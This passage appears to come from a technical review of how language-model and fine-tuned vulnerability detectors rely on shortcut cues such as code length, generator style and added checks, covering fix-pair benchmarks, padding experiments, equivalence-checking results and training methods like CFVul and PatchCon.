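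A further experiment put related questions into one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score rose from 60.7% to 86.2% on the original Juliet code but fell from 36.9% to 12.3% on the variants. Li, Branco and colleagues suggest that the model remembered Juliet from its training. It may have, but seeing both versions together also makes the original task easier. The fall may come from the scoring. The separate scores match the accuracy per question, while the joint score appears to require every answer in a group to be right. If the model answered two questions independently with 36.9% accuracy, it would get both right 13.6% of the time, which is close to the joint score of 12.3%.

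### When a language model writes the flaws

In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate training and test data for vulnerability detection. They took PrimeVul functions associated with CWE-20 (improper input validation) and asked the model to reverse each function's label with a minimal edit. One edit added a parameter called `user_input` to a harmless function and passed it on without validation.

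They then trained a neural network that reads code as a graph, using different mixtures of original and rewritten functions. The network trained only on originals got 4.5% of the test pairs right and called both versions safe in 95.4%. The network trained on an equal mixture of originals and rewrites got 95.8% right. This is far above any pair-correct score on ordinary fix pairs, but the origin of the functions could also explain it.

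| | Written by developers | Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 13,349 | 429 |
| Labelled vulnerable | 429 | 13,349 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions, and developers wrote 97% of the safe ones. A model that could recognise only GPT-4o-mini's style, and flagged everything in that style, would get about 97% of pairs right and reverse the other 3%, where the developer's version is the vulnerable one. The network trained on the equal mixture got 95.8% right and reversed 3.8%.

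This resemblance does not prove that the network learned to recognise the author. Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of function in training to balance the labels, which may have made authorship a less useful cue. Another mixture produced no reversed pairs and still got 93.7% right, which an authorship rule alone would not do. But the test set cannot rule out authorship as a large part of the explanation. Publishing separate results for the pairs in which a developer wrote the vulnerable version would be a simple check, because a model that relied on authorship would reverse them.

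The rewrites also contain more obvious cues, such as the comment "Introduced vulnerability" and a parameter called `user_input` in the published examples. Converting code into a graph may discard the comments, but a language model trained on the text would receive them. Egea and colleagues acknowledge that some generated edits may be unrealistic or noisy, and they leave formal verification to future work.

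### Checking the construction

The best way to keep a generator's style from revealing the label is to edit both programs in each pair. For VISION, GPT-4o-mini could rewrite every function twice, once to reverse the label and once to keep it. A study could then compare only the two rewrites, which would share GPT-4o-mini's style. Oza and colleagues do something similar by giving each kind of edit a preserving and a breaking version, so the traces of an edit do not reveal whether it broke the program.

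A simple classifier can reveal cues that remain. The researcher trains it to predict the label from surface features alone, such as word counts, the number of `if` statements and the presence of comments, then tests it on programs with no variants in its training data. With equal numbers of flawed and sound variants, its accuracy should be close to 50%. If accuracy is higher, the features that help the classifier most show what to repair.

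The four versions of `store_name` would fail this check if every program in the set used the same numbers and types, because 640 would appear only in flawed code and `unsigned` only in sound code. Varying the numbers and types across programs fixes this, since a limit of 640 can then be too high for one buffer and low enough for another. The classifier then has to compare the limit with the buffer's size, which it cannot do from word counts alone.

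A set that passes this check may still contain giveaway features, since a language model can pick up ones that a simple classifier misses. If the set fails, a tested model still may not use the cue, particularly if it has not trained on the set. Existing collections can fail badly; Bian and colleagues found that ranking PrimeVul's functions by length alone works about as well as a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

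Variants can also have the wrong label. Suppose a researcher adds `assert(len <= 64);` to the flawed version, expecting the check to be ineffective because released software is often compiled without assertions. If the program is compiled with assertions enabled, the check stops it before the overflow, and the version labeled flawed is safe. If a fifth of the supposedly ineffective checks actually worked, a perfect detector would flag only 80% of the variants labeled flawed that contain a check. Its measured flaw effect would be 0.90 instead of 1, and its measured cue effect would be 0.10 instead of 0.

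Running the programs catches many of these errors. A 200-byte message should overflow both flawed versions of `store_name` and neither sound one. A 1,000-byte message should make the version with the 640 limit return early, which confirms that its check runs but is too weak. A successful run is weaker evidence that a version is sound, as with ARVO's crash tests.

None of these steps can reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since a flaw and five cues with two settings each require 64 versions of every program. A model's errors and internal workings can suggest which cues to vary. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examined attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between parts of a text, and found that those most important for vulnerability detection responded more to safe-looking code than to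 flaws. Familiar safety checks are therefore an obvious cue to test, although other models may work differently.

### Program equivalence

The same design works for other judgements about code. In equivalence checking, a model judges whether two programs always produce the same output. The natural cue is how similar the programs look. Similar-looking programs are often equivalent, but changing one comparison can make them behave differently, and programs that look nothing alike can solve the same problem.

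CETBench, a benchmark by Oza and colleagues, contains all four combinations. Some items start as two copies of one Python program, and others as two correct solutions by different people. Oza and colleagues then apply one to five edits, which either all preserve behaviour or include at least one that breaks it. The table shows how often each model answered "equivalent", calculated from the published accuracies. The last two columns are main effects in percentage points.

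| Model | Similar, equivalent | Similar, not equivalent | Different, equivalent | Different, not equivalent | Effect of equivalence | Effect of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 7.0% | 54.8% | 7.4% | 65 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 19.0% | 71.8% | 22.6% | 64 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 69.5% | 76.9% | 60.3% | 23 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 99.8% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 1 | 14 |

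Mistral-7B's answers depend on how similar the programs look and hardly at all on whether they are equivalent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o respond mainly to equivalence, so they don't rely on similarity alone. But for GPT-5.1, the effect of equivalence depends strongly on similarity. It accepts only 55% of the equivalent programs that look different, so some of its correct rejections in the next column may also be due to the programs looking different. Oza and colleagues found such cases when they read models' explanations. Many correct answers of "not equivalent" were explained by the choice of algorithm, without identifying the error that the edit had introduced.

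Some of the similarity effect comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from a shortcut. Proving that two different algorithms agree on every input is harder than comparing two near-copies, so a careful person would also make more mistakes on it.

In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 program pairs in six categories. The best model, o3-mini, had an accuracy of 78.0%. In the category for CUDA, a language for graphics processors, the equivalent pairs are heavily reorganised versions of the same program. o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of these, but it was right about 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs. The non-equivalent pairs came from entirely different programs, so the category lacks programs that look like reorganised versions of each other but behave differently. Li, Wei and colleagues made two such examples by removing one synchronisation instruction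 at a time, so that parts of the program could read data too early or overwrite it too soon. o3-mini had correctly judged the original pair equivalent, and it wrongly gave the same answer for both altered pairs. Two examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that such pairs could reveal errors that the category's existing pairs miss.

Balanced labels can also make a model that always gives the same answer look like it is guessing. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that Mistral-7B scored 51% on EquiBench's Python pairs, close to chance. On their own set of human-written programs, it judged practically every equivalent pair to be equivalent but recognized only 2% to 3% of the non-equivalent pairs. o4-mini got 80% to 93% right for each combination of label and programming language.

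All 200 program pairs in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) are equivalent, so a model could get every verdict right by always answering "equivalent". The researchers therefore also asked the models for proofs that software can check. Five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, gave the correct verdict on at least 66% of the pairs, but the share of their proofs that passed without feedback ranged from 36% to 94%. A valid proof makes it unlikely that the model was right by luck, but equivalent pairs alone cannot show how often a model would call non-equivalent programs equivalent.

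### Misused variables

A misused variable is one that appears where the program needs another, such as `width` in place of `height`. CETBench creates a related error by renaming a variable in some places but not others. Its behavior-preserving version renames the variable everywhere. Both versions introduce a new name, so a model cannot detect the error from the new name alone.

Oza and colleagues found that GPT-4o handled this kind of edit better than the others, and they suspected that such errors were easy to spot. They built another test set without renaming. For programs that started as different solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy on broken pairs fell from 77.4% to 65.5%. But its accuracy on equivalent pairs rose from 71.8% to 80.5%, so much of the change comes from answering "equivalent" more often. The gap between its acceptance rates for equivalent and broken pairs fell only from 49 to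 46 points. For programs that started as identical copies, the gap fell from 78 to 70 points, which modestly supports their explanation.

Partial renaming may be easy to detect because it can leave a name that the program never defines, which a model could find without understanding what the variable is for. A harder test would substitute another variable that is in scope and has the right type. To separate the cue from the error, half of the correct programs would need equally unusual variable choices, and half of the faulty ones would need ordinary-looking choices.

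## Length, a cue that fixes themselves introduce

The repair to `store_name` added two lines. Most security fixes also lengthen the function, because developers often repair a flaw by adding a check. The two versions in a fix pair therefore usually differ in length as well as in the flaw, and a detector that uses length as a cue can rank them very well or very badly, depending on its training data.

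### Two opposite patterns

Bian and colleagues sorted the functions in PrimeVul's training set by token count into five groups of about equal size. In the shortest group (up to 79 tokens), 0.27% of the functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest (more than 660 tokens). Longer functions have more places for a mistake, so this difference need not be an error in the data.

Within fix pairs, the pattern is the opposite. The vulnerable version is shorter in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs and in 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used.

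The table shows how two rules that use only length would perform on PrimeVul's test set. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. PairRank makes the same comparison within each pair. The second rule's figures are calculated from the first's.

| Scoring method | AUROC, all functions | PairRank |
|---|---|---|
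| Longer means more dangerous | 0.813 | 13.6% |
| Shorter means more dangerous | 0.187 | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.836 | 41.9% |

A detector trained on ordinary functions may learn to score longer code higher, which would put most fix pairs in the wrong order because the fixed version is usually longer. PrimeVul's training set includes repaired versions as harmless examples, but they make up only about 2% of it. A detector trained only on pairs may learn the opposite, since it can rank most of them correctly by scoring the shorter version higher, without finding any flaws.

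Results on BigVul suggest that the training data determines the direction of the length effect. CodeBERT trained on BigVul ranks 60.2% of its test pairs correctly, and 82% of the pairs in which the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%. Length is a weaker sign of vulnerability in BigVul than in PrimeVul, and BigVul's training data includes the repaired versions of 98% of its vulnerable functions. Bian and colleagues changed each of these conditions and retrained the model.

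| BigVul training data | PairRank, all pairs | PairRank, function grew by more than 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 82% |
| Stronger link between length and vulnerability | 52.7% | 61% |
| Repaired versions removed | 47.8% | 51% |
| Both changes | 45.3% | 44% |

F1 stayed between 0.559 and 0.572 throughout, so anyone checking only this usual score would have missed the change. The 82% is consistent with a model that treats the shorter version as the vulnerable one. But larger fixes also give a model more evidence of a repair, so the figure does not prove that the model used length.

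### How length can reverse a pair

Bian and colleagues call a pair a fix reversal when the repaired version gets the higher vulnerability score. This is broader than the reversed outcome (P-R), because both scores can be on the same side of the alarm threshold. They trained four detectors on PrimeVul and grouped the test pairs by how much the fix changed the function's length. The table gives PairRank and leaves out 25 pairs in which both versions have the same length.

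| Effect of the fix on length | Pairs | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 60.2% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| 2% to 5% longer | 89 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| 5% to 15% longer | 119 | 34.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| More than 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 31.9% | 19.2% |

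All four detectors do worse as the fix adds more code. But if length alone determined their scores, they would correctly rank nearly all of the 64 pairs in which the fix shortened the function. Only CodeT5 ranks clearly more than 50% of these pairs correctly, and with so few pairs the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way.

A fix changes content and length together, so Bian and colleagues split the difference between the two scores. Let *s(c, L)* be the score for code with content *c* and length *L*, with a plus sign for the vulnerable version and a minus sign for the repaired one:

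*s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁻, L⁻) = [s(c⁺, L⁻) − s(c⁻, L⁻)] + [s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁺, L⁻)]*

The first bracket is the content term, which compares the two contents at the same length. The second is the length term, which compares the vulnerable content at the two lengths. Suppose a detector scores the unchecked `store_name` 0.40 and the repaired version 0.48, and would score the unchecked code 0.55 if it were as long as the repaired version. The content term is then +0.07 and the length term is −0.15. The detector responds correctly to the content, but the effect of length is larger, so the repaired version gets the higher score.

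A reversal is certain when three conditions hold:

1. The score rises with length when the content stays the same.
2. The fix makes the function longer.
3. The length term is larger in size than the content term.

A pair can also reverse without a length effect if the content term is negative. For example, a detector might treat the pointer arithmetic in a new check as a sign of danger.

### Padding the vulnerable version

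The term *s(c⁺, L⁻)* refers to the vulnerable code at the length of the repaired code, a program that does not exist. Bian and colleagues approximated it by adding text that has no effect when the program runs. In one of their examples, a function that reads ZIP files in the operating system SerenityOS, the fix added checks on the lengths of a file name and an extra field. CodeBERT's score rose past the alarm threshold after the fix, but it also rose past the threshold when the researchers left the flaw in place and inserted wordless comments as long as the added code.

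They repeated this on 133 PrimeVul pairs in which the fix had lengthened the function and all the changes were near its beginning. The padding was real comments from harmless functions, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors, bounds or safety. The table gives PairRank. In the last row, they padded the vulnerable version by twice the original length difference, which made it the longer one.

| Versions compared | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
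|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 12% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| Same padding in both versions | 20% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| Vulnerable version padded to equal length | 83% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| Vulnerable version padded until longer | 91% | 59% | 70% | 89% |

Comments alone reversed the order in most pairs. Bian and colleagues conclude that length is the main cause of reversal in these pairs. The pairs are atypical, since the detectors initially ranked only 12% to 28% of them correctly, compared with 42% to 46% of all test pairs.

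Padding both versions does not fully separate the effect of length from that of the inserted text, although Bian and colleagues say it does. Suppose a detector gives functions higher scores when they contain comments, whatever their length. Adding the same comments to both versions would raise both scores and leave their order unchanged. Adding them only to the vulnerable version would raise only that version's score. A detector that responds to comments could therefore produce the same pattern as one that responds to length.

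Changing the padding is a better test. Bian and colleagues also tried padding with comments written by a language model, unused variable declarations, and comments made only of hyphens. The table shows PairRank when the vulnerable version was padded until it was longer.

| Padding | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments | 91% | 59% | 70% | 89% |
| Generated comments | 71% | 41% | 56% | 89% |
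| Unused variables | 72% | 53% | 31% | 62% |
| Hyphens | 45% | 37% | 20% | 92% |

CodeT5 ranks most pairs correctly with every kind of padding, which is strong evidence that it responds to length itself. CodeBERT's PairRank also rises with every kind, but hyphens don't bring it above 50%. UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT do no better with hyphens than when both versions are padded, so they seem to respond to the kind of text added, not just the number of tokens.

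The equal-length results need the same caution. They compare a function containing a comment with one containing a new check in the same place, so they depend partly on how the detector treats the comment. CodeBERT's figure is 83% with real comments but only 28% with hyphens, so the 83% does not by itself show that CodeBERT recognises the flaw once length is equal.

### How CFVul tries to remove the effect

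Bian and colleagues designed CFVul to reduce this dependence on length. The detector reads long functions in overlapping windows and combines the windows into one representation of the code. Its final part, which produces the score, also receives the function's length as a separate number, so researchers can change the stated length without editing the code.

Training and use work as follows:

1. For ordinary training, the detector receives each function with its true length and learns to predict the label.
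2. For each fix pair, it also receives both versions with the same stated length, the average of their two log lengths.
3. An extra loss penalises it if the vulnerable version does not score clearly higher. If *d* is the vulnerable version's raw score minus the repaired version's, the loss is *log(1 + e⁻ᵈ)*. This is 0.69 for a tie, 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 2.13 for a deficit of 2.
4. In use, the detector receives a single function. It calculates the vulnerability probability at 32 reference lengths drawn from the training data, ignoring the true length, and reports the average.

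The averaging uses the same set of stated lengths for every function, so the length input cannot favour long functions. Statisticians do something similar when they compare death rates in two countries by applying both to the same age distribution.

CFVul reached a PairRank of 59.4% on PrimeVul, compared with 41.9% for CodeBERT. For fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%, PairRank rose from 25.8% to 48.4%. Three other training methods meant to reduce reliance on length reached only 39% to 44% on all pairs. One reweighted the length groups, another trained a separate model for each group, and the third focused training on the group with the largest loss, but none compared the two versions of the same function.

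Most of the improvement seems to come from training on pairs. A model with the windows and the pair loss, but without the length input or averaging, reached 58.1%. Giving each version its own length in step 2 produced 59.0%, so the common length made almost no difference. The length input and averaging helped more with separate functions, together reducing the correlation between length and score among harmless functions from 0.83 to 0.67.

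That remaining correlation is strong because the representation of the code also contains information about length. When Bian and colleagues padded vulnerable functions with real comments, CFVul scored the padded copy higher than the original in 74% of cases, compared with 98% for CodeBERT. CFVul also puts about four in ten pairs in the wrong order, rising to slightly more than half among the pairs in which the fix adds the most code. These results come from one training run, so they do not show how much a new run would change them.

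### Replacing one shortcut with another

The pair loss rewards any feature that is more common in repaired code, including greater length. Stating the same length for both versions doesn't prevent this, because the detector can still infer length from the code. Bian and colleagues report a correlation that helps check for this, between how much each fix lengthens the function and how much the detector's score rises after the fix. The correlation is positive if larger additions tend to come with larger score increases, and negative if they tend to come with smaller ones.

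On PrimeVul, this correlation was +0.32 for CodeBERT and −0.05 for CFVul, which suggests that CFVul removed the old bias without creating much of the opposite one. But increasing the weight of the pair loss from 0.2 to 0.5 raised PairRank to 64.3% and moved the correlation to −0.23. The detector trained with the higher weight was also worse at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated harmless ones of similar length. On BigVul, CFVul raised PairRank from 60.2% to 69.9% but moved the correlation from CodeBERT's −0.40 to −0.55. At least part of that gain in PairRank could come from a stronger preference for the shorter version.

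CFVul might also have learned something like Rule B, that an added check means the code is safe. That rule would fully satisfy the pair loss for `store_name`. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes that resemble a fix but leave the flaw in place. CFVul ranked at least 58% of pairs correctly even in the group where the fix shortened the function, which is some evidence against the simplest shortcuts. But that group has only 64 pairs, and a fix can add a check and still shorten the function by deleting other code.

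The same uncertainty applies to PatchCon, a newer detector from Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026). They trained CodeBERT with extra weight on fix pairs, and it got 32.6% of 432 Linux kernel pairs right. Its score fell from 0.74 to 0.26 after one patch added a condition that excludes objects already marked as dead, and from 0.99 to 0.06 after another added boundary checks. Lu and colleagues interpret these drops as sensitivity to the meaning of the fixes, but a detector that treats added checks as a sign of safety would respond the same way. PatchCon does not always follow such a rule, since its score stayed above 0.99 after a third patch added a missing null check. Lu and colleagues compare PatchCon with several other detectors, but not with a rule that flags the shorter version.

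The version of `store_name` with the useless check `if (len > 640) return;` would distinguish between these explanations, because it is only one character longer than the repaired version. A detector that relies on length or on the presence of a check would give the two versions nearly the same score.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) uses this kind of test for web applications that fail to restrict access properly. It alters real fixes so that the check remains but no longer blocks the forbidden access. Of 31 such near misses, the coding agent Claude Code flagged 27 and OpenAI's Codex CLI flagged 30. Claude Code both flagged the near miss and cleared the real fix in 24 cases, and Codex CLI did so in 23. So these agents were not simply clearing any code that contained a check, but the result is little evidence about small fine-tuned detectors such as CFVul.

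### Checking for any cue

Length is easy to measure, so it is a good example of how to investigate a suspected cue. Researchers can test how well length alone predicts the label, compare programs of equal length, and change a program's length directly.

#### Cue-only baselines

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 simple measurements of each PrimeVul function, such as the number of loops and the depth of nesting. Its F1 was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of the language models they tested. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the classifier's F1. But removing any one measurement hardly affected the result, because the others carry much of the same information, so removing cues one at a time can make every cue look unimportant.

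A baseline for pairs should test length in both directions, since the rule "longer is dangerous" gets a PairRank of 13.6% on PrimeVul and "shorter is dangerous" gets 86.4%. It should also include seemingly trivial features. In BigVul's original files, 59% of the functions changed by security fixes had spaces at the ends of lines, compared with 2.3% of unchanged functions. Bian and colleagues removed these spaces before training.

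Scores broken down by length need a baseline too. *SoK* found that language models had higher F1 scores on longer functions and suggested that longer functions may be easier for them. But F1 also rises when a larger share of the functions is vulnerable. A model that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.005 on the shortest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions and 0.17 on the longest fifth. A higher F1 on long functions therefore doesn't show by itself that models analyse them better.

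#### Matched comparisons

Bian and colleagues also calculated a length-matched AUROC, which compares each vulnerable function only with harmless functions within about 5% of its length. They calculated it separately for the five length groups and averaged the results, so that long functions would not dominate.

| Scoring method | Ordinary AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 |
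| Word counts | 0.848 | 0.647 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 |
| CFVul | 0.806 | 0.675 |

Matching reduces the length rule to chance and changes the ranking of the other methods. Word counts have the highest ordinary AUROC in the table, but GraphCodeBERT is best once length is matched. CFVul has the lowest ordinary AUROC but does about as well as CodeBERT on matched functions, so its lower ordinary score mostly reflects the loss of length as a cue. That loss may be a drawback for someone deciding which files to inspect first, who could reasonably use length, but not for someone checking whether a repair worked, who should not.

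The same tolerance can fail for fix pairs, because the repaired version is usually longer even when the difference is small. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested their probes (classifiers of internal activations) on 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. The vulnerable version was longer in only 125 of their 1,000 pairs, so the repaired version must be longer in at least 439 of the 564. Always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one would therefore be correct for at least 78% of these pairs, and the median probe also scored 78%. Cichoń and Dmitruk report a score of 50% for length on these pairs, which is inconsistent with their counts.

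A better approach is to weight lengthened and shortened pairs equally. A rule based only on the direction of the length change then scores 50%, whichever version it favours. On PrimeVul, CodeT5 ranks 40% of the lengthened pairs and 60% of the shortened ones correctly, for an average of 50%. CodeBERT's average is 45%. Length can therefore account for CodeT5's overall tendency to reverse pairs. CodeBERT may have another bias as well, but 64 shortened pairs are too few to be sure.

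#### Direct changes

Weissberg and colleagues used real edits to test whether their measurements affect a detector's score. For each PrimeVul function, they took the commits before and after the recorded version and compared changes in the measurements with changes in the score. The measurements explained 42% of the variation in score changes for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

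They interpret the figures for the three smaller models as evidence of a causal effect. Real commits keep the code natural but also change what it does. A commit that adds a loop raises the loop count and may introduce a flaw, and a detector could be responding to either. Padding changes the program's behaviour less but produces less natural code, and the results can depend on the kind of padding. An effect that appears with both real edits and several kinds of padding is much harder to attribute to anything except the cue.

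## What happens when models are trained on pairs

If a detector relies on features that flawed and repaired code share, training it on fix pairs is an obvious remedy. But the detector may then learn what repaired code usually looks like instead of how to find the flaw, as is also a risk with CFVul.

### The same flaws with different harmless examples

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data in a framework called TrapEval. They built two datasets that share 24,747 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes, then added 19,418 repaired versions of those functions to one and 19,418 unrelated harmless functions to the other. They fine-tuned five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested every model on both. They also trained each model in two ways, once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning first.

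The verdict-only Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 83.65% when trained and tested with unrelated functions, and 66.06% when trained and tested with repaired versions. After training with unrelated functions, it flagged 94.38% of the repaired versions. The table averages the results of all five models.

| Output | Harmless functions in training | Harmless functions in testing | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
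|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Unrelated | 82.3% | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 |
| Verdict only | Unrelated | Repaired | 72.6% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| Verdict only | Repaired | Repaired | 65.0% | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| Verdict only | Repaired | Unrelated | 65.6% | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Unrelated | 64.9% | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Repaired | 59.4% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 |
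| With reasoning | Repaired | Repaired | 55.8% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 |
| With reasoning | Repaired | Unrelated | 54.7% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 2.1 |

F1 is a poor measure here. About 57% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a model that flags every function gets an F1 of 72.8%, slightly more than the 72.6% in the second row. By F1, training with unrelated functions seems to prepare a model for repaired code better than training on repaired code does. The ranking is reversed in the last column, which equals the net score on complete pairs, with 9.5 points for training on repaired code and 2.7 for training with unrelated functions. Accuracy is misleading in the same way, because flagging every function is right 57% of the time.

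Wrong labels lower these figures. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which only 52% of the vulnerable labels in CVEfixes and 60% of those in DiverseVul were correct. If 60% of the vulnerable labels in the merged data are correct, the 9.5 points would correspond to about 16 points on pairs with a real flaw.

The false-positive rate of 94% may partly reflect memorisation. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. If their test sets did too, a model should have the same recall on both. But the verdict-only models trained with unrelated functions flagged 83.4% of the vulnerable functions in one test set and 97.3% in the other. Huang and colleagues probably split the two datasets into training and test sets separately. Most of the vulnerable functions in the second test set would then have been in the training data, and a model that had memorised one would tend to flag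 its nearly identical repaired version too. The models still learned very little about patches, but their false-positive rate on new code may be lower than 94%.

Training with reasoning reduces the false alarms, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but mostly because the models flag less code overall. Among models trained with unrelated functions, the false-positive rate on repaired code fell by 39 points and recall fell by 37. Among models trained on repaired versions, those that reasoned were worse at telling the two versions apart. This could be because GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning examples after seeing the correct label, the kind of weakness and the developer's commit message, none of which the trained model receives.

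Seven label-preserving edits to the test functions, such as random names or an unused extra function, lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the verdict-only models, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for the models that reasoned. The reasoning models' stability means little on repaired code, because they could barely tell the versions apart before the edits. It means more on unrelated functions, which they were better at telling apart to begin with. F1 alone doesn't show whether the verdict-only models became worse at judging code or just flagged fewer functions.

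#### Larger patches and higher scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether the size of the patch matters by retraining the models on data in which every vulnerable function has exactly one repaired partner. They measured each pair's similarity with CodeBLEU, which combines matches in text, syntax and data flow. The verdict-only models were 51% to 54% accurate on the most similar pairs and 58% to 64% accurate on the least similar. The rank correlation between similarity and performance ranged from −0.03 to −0.07 and was statistically significant for all five models.

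Such a weak correlation is almost useless for predicting a single answer, but the trend across many pairs can still be sizeable. Qwen3-8B's net score was 8% on the most similar pairs and 28% on the least similar. This trend is still poor evidence of a shortcut. Larger changes are easier to notice, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so a detector that analysed the code properly but sometimes made mistakes would show the same pattern. The models trained to reason showed no reliable trend, but their scores were so close to chance that a trend would be hard to detect.

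F1 again moved the wrong way after retraining. When the training data had equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, Qwen3-8B's flag rate fell from about 68% to 44%. Its F1 fell from 66% to about 54%, even though its recall minus false-positive rate rose from 10 to 13 points. The two test sets differ somewhat, but a modest change in the balance of labels probably caused much of the drop in flag rate.

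Another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, sorted the errors in the models' written reasoning into eight categories. Misreading the order in which code runs and holding wrong beliefs about library functions were more common in false alarms than in missed flaws. For Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with unrelated functions and tested on repaired ones, these two categories accounted for about 50% of the false alarms and 11% of the missed flaws. Confusing one kind of weakness with another and overlooking problems between parts of a program that run at the same time were more common in missed flaws. The percentages are rough because Qwen3.5-plus classified the errors by comparing the models' reasoning with explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote. Many of these errors look like failed analysis, which can occur without a shortcut.

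### Training that changes only the flag rate

Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned models on ordinary data and used pairs only for testing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on each of five datasets, producing 15 models. They tested these on the 417 Linux kernel pairs in CWE-Trace, with and without a hint about the kind of weakness. The best average accuracy in the study, 52.1%, came from CodeLlama, which they had not fine-tuned. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B trained on LineVul's data, scored 50.4%.

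The table shows Llama's results on the older pairs without a hint. Accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and a missing verdict counts as an error.

| Fine-tuning data | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |
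| LineVul | 0.3% | 89.8% | 45.1% |
| Devign | 0.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Training on PrimeVul made Llama label almost everything safe, and training on VDISC made it label almost everything vulnerable. Neither dataset improved its ability to tell the two versions apart. The Llama model trained on Devign rarely gave a verdict.

Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute the poor results to a stable bias in each original model that fine-tuning cannot overcome. Their figures for Llama do not fit this well, because fine-tuning changed its bias easily. Its score on their Directional Failure Index went from −41 to −92 after fine-tuning on PrimeVul, and to +86 after fine-tuning on VDISC. For DeepSeek-R1, they appear to compare fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter variants with an untuned 7-billion-parameter version, so the effect of training cannot be separated from the effect of size.

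A simpler explanation is that the training data did little to reward learning the difference. Repaired versions make up a small share, if any, of the harmless functions in these datasets. Zibaeirad and Vieira suggest training on pairs as a next step.

### Objectives that use both versions

#### Contrastive learning

Ding and colleagues had already tried contrastive learning on UniXcoder in 2024. A model turns each function into a list of numbers, called its representation. Contrastive learning trains the model to give similar representations to functions that belong together and different ones to functions that do not. Ding and colleagues tested the result on commits later than those in the training data, though the same projects could appear in both sets, and found a marginal gain at best.

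Lu and colleagues apply the idea directly to fix pairs in PatchCon. They train CodeBERT on two safe functions, two vulnerable functions, a random vulnerable function with a random safe one, or a function with its repaired version. The usual classification loss applies to every function. Similar functions of the same class attract each other, while the last two kinds of pair receive a penalty for being too alike:

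*penalty = w × log(1 + e^((s − m)/τ))*

Here *s* is the similarity of the two representations, *m* is a chosen margin and *τ* is 0.07. The weight *w* is 2 for fix pairs and 1 for random ones. If the similarity of the two versions of `store_name` is 0.14 above the margin, the penalty is 4.3, and if it is 0.14 below, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty pushes the two representations apart but doesn't depend on which version is vulnerable, so the model has to learn that from the classification loss.

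The table compares PatchCon with plain CodeBERT and two other contrastive methods. SCL-CVD does not treat fix pairs specially, and DELTA uses them but gives them no extra weight. The last two columns show result counts for 111 Linux kernel pairs from May 2025, more than a year after the latest vulnerability in the training data.

| Model | P-C | P-R | Net score | New pairs correct | New pairs reversed |
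|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5 | 2 |
| SCL-CVD | 15.1% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 15 | 3 |
| DELTA | 20.6% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 14 | 2 |
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 12.0% | 20.6% | 18 | 12 |

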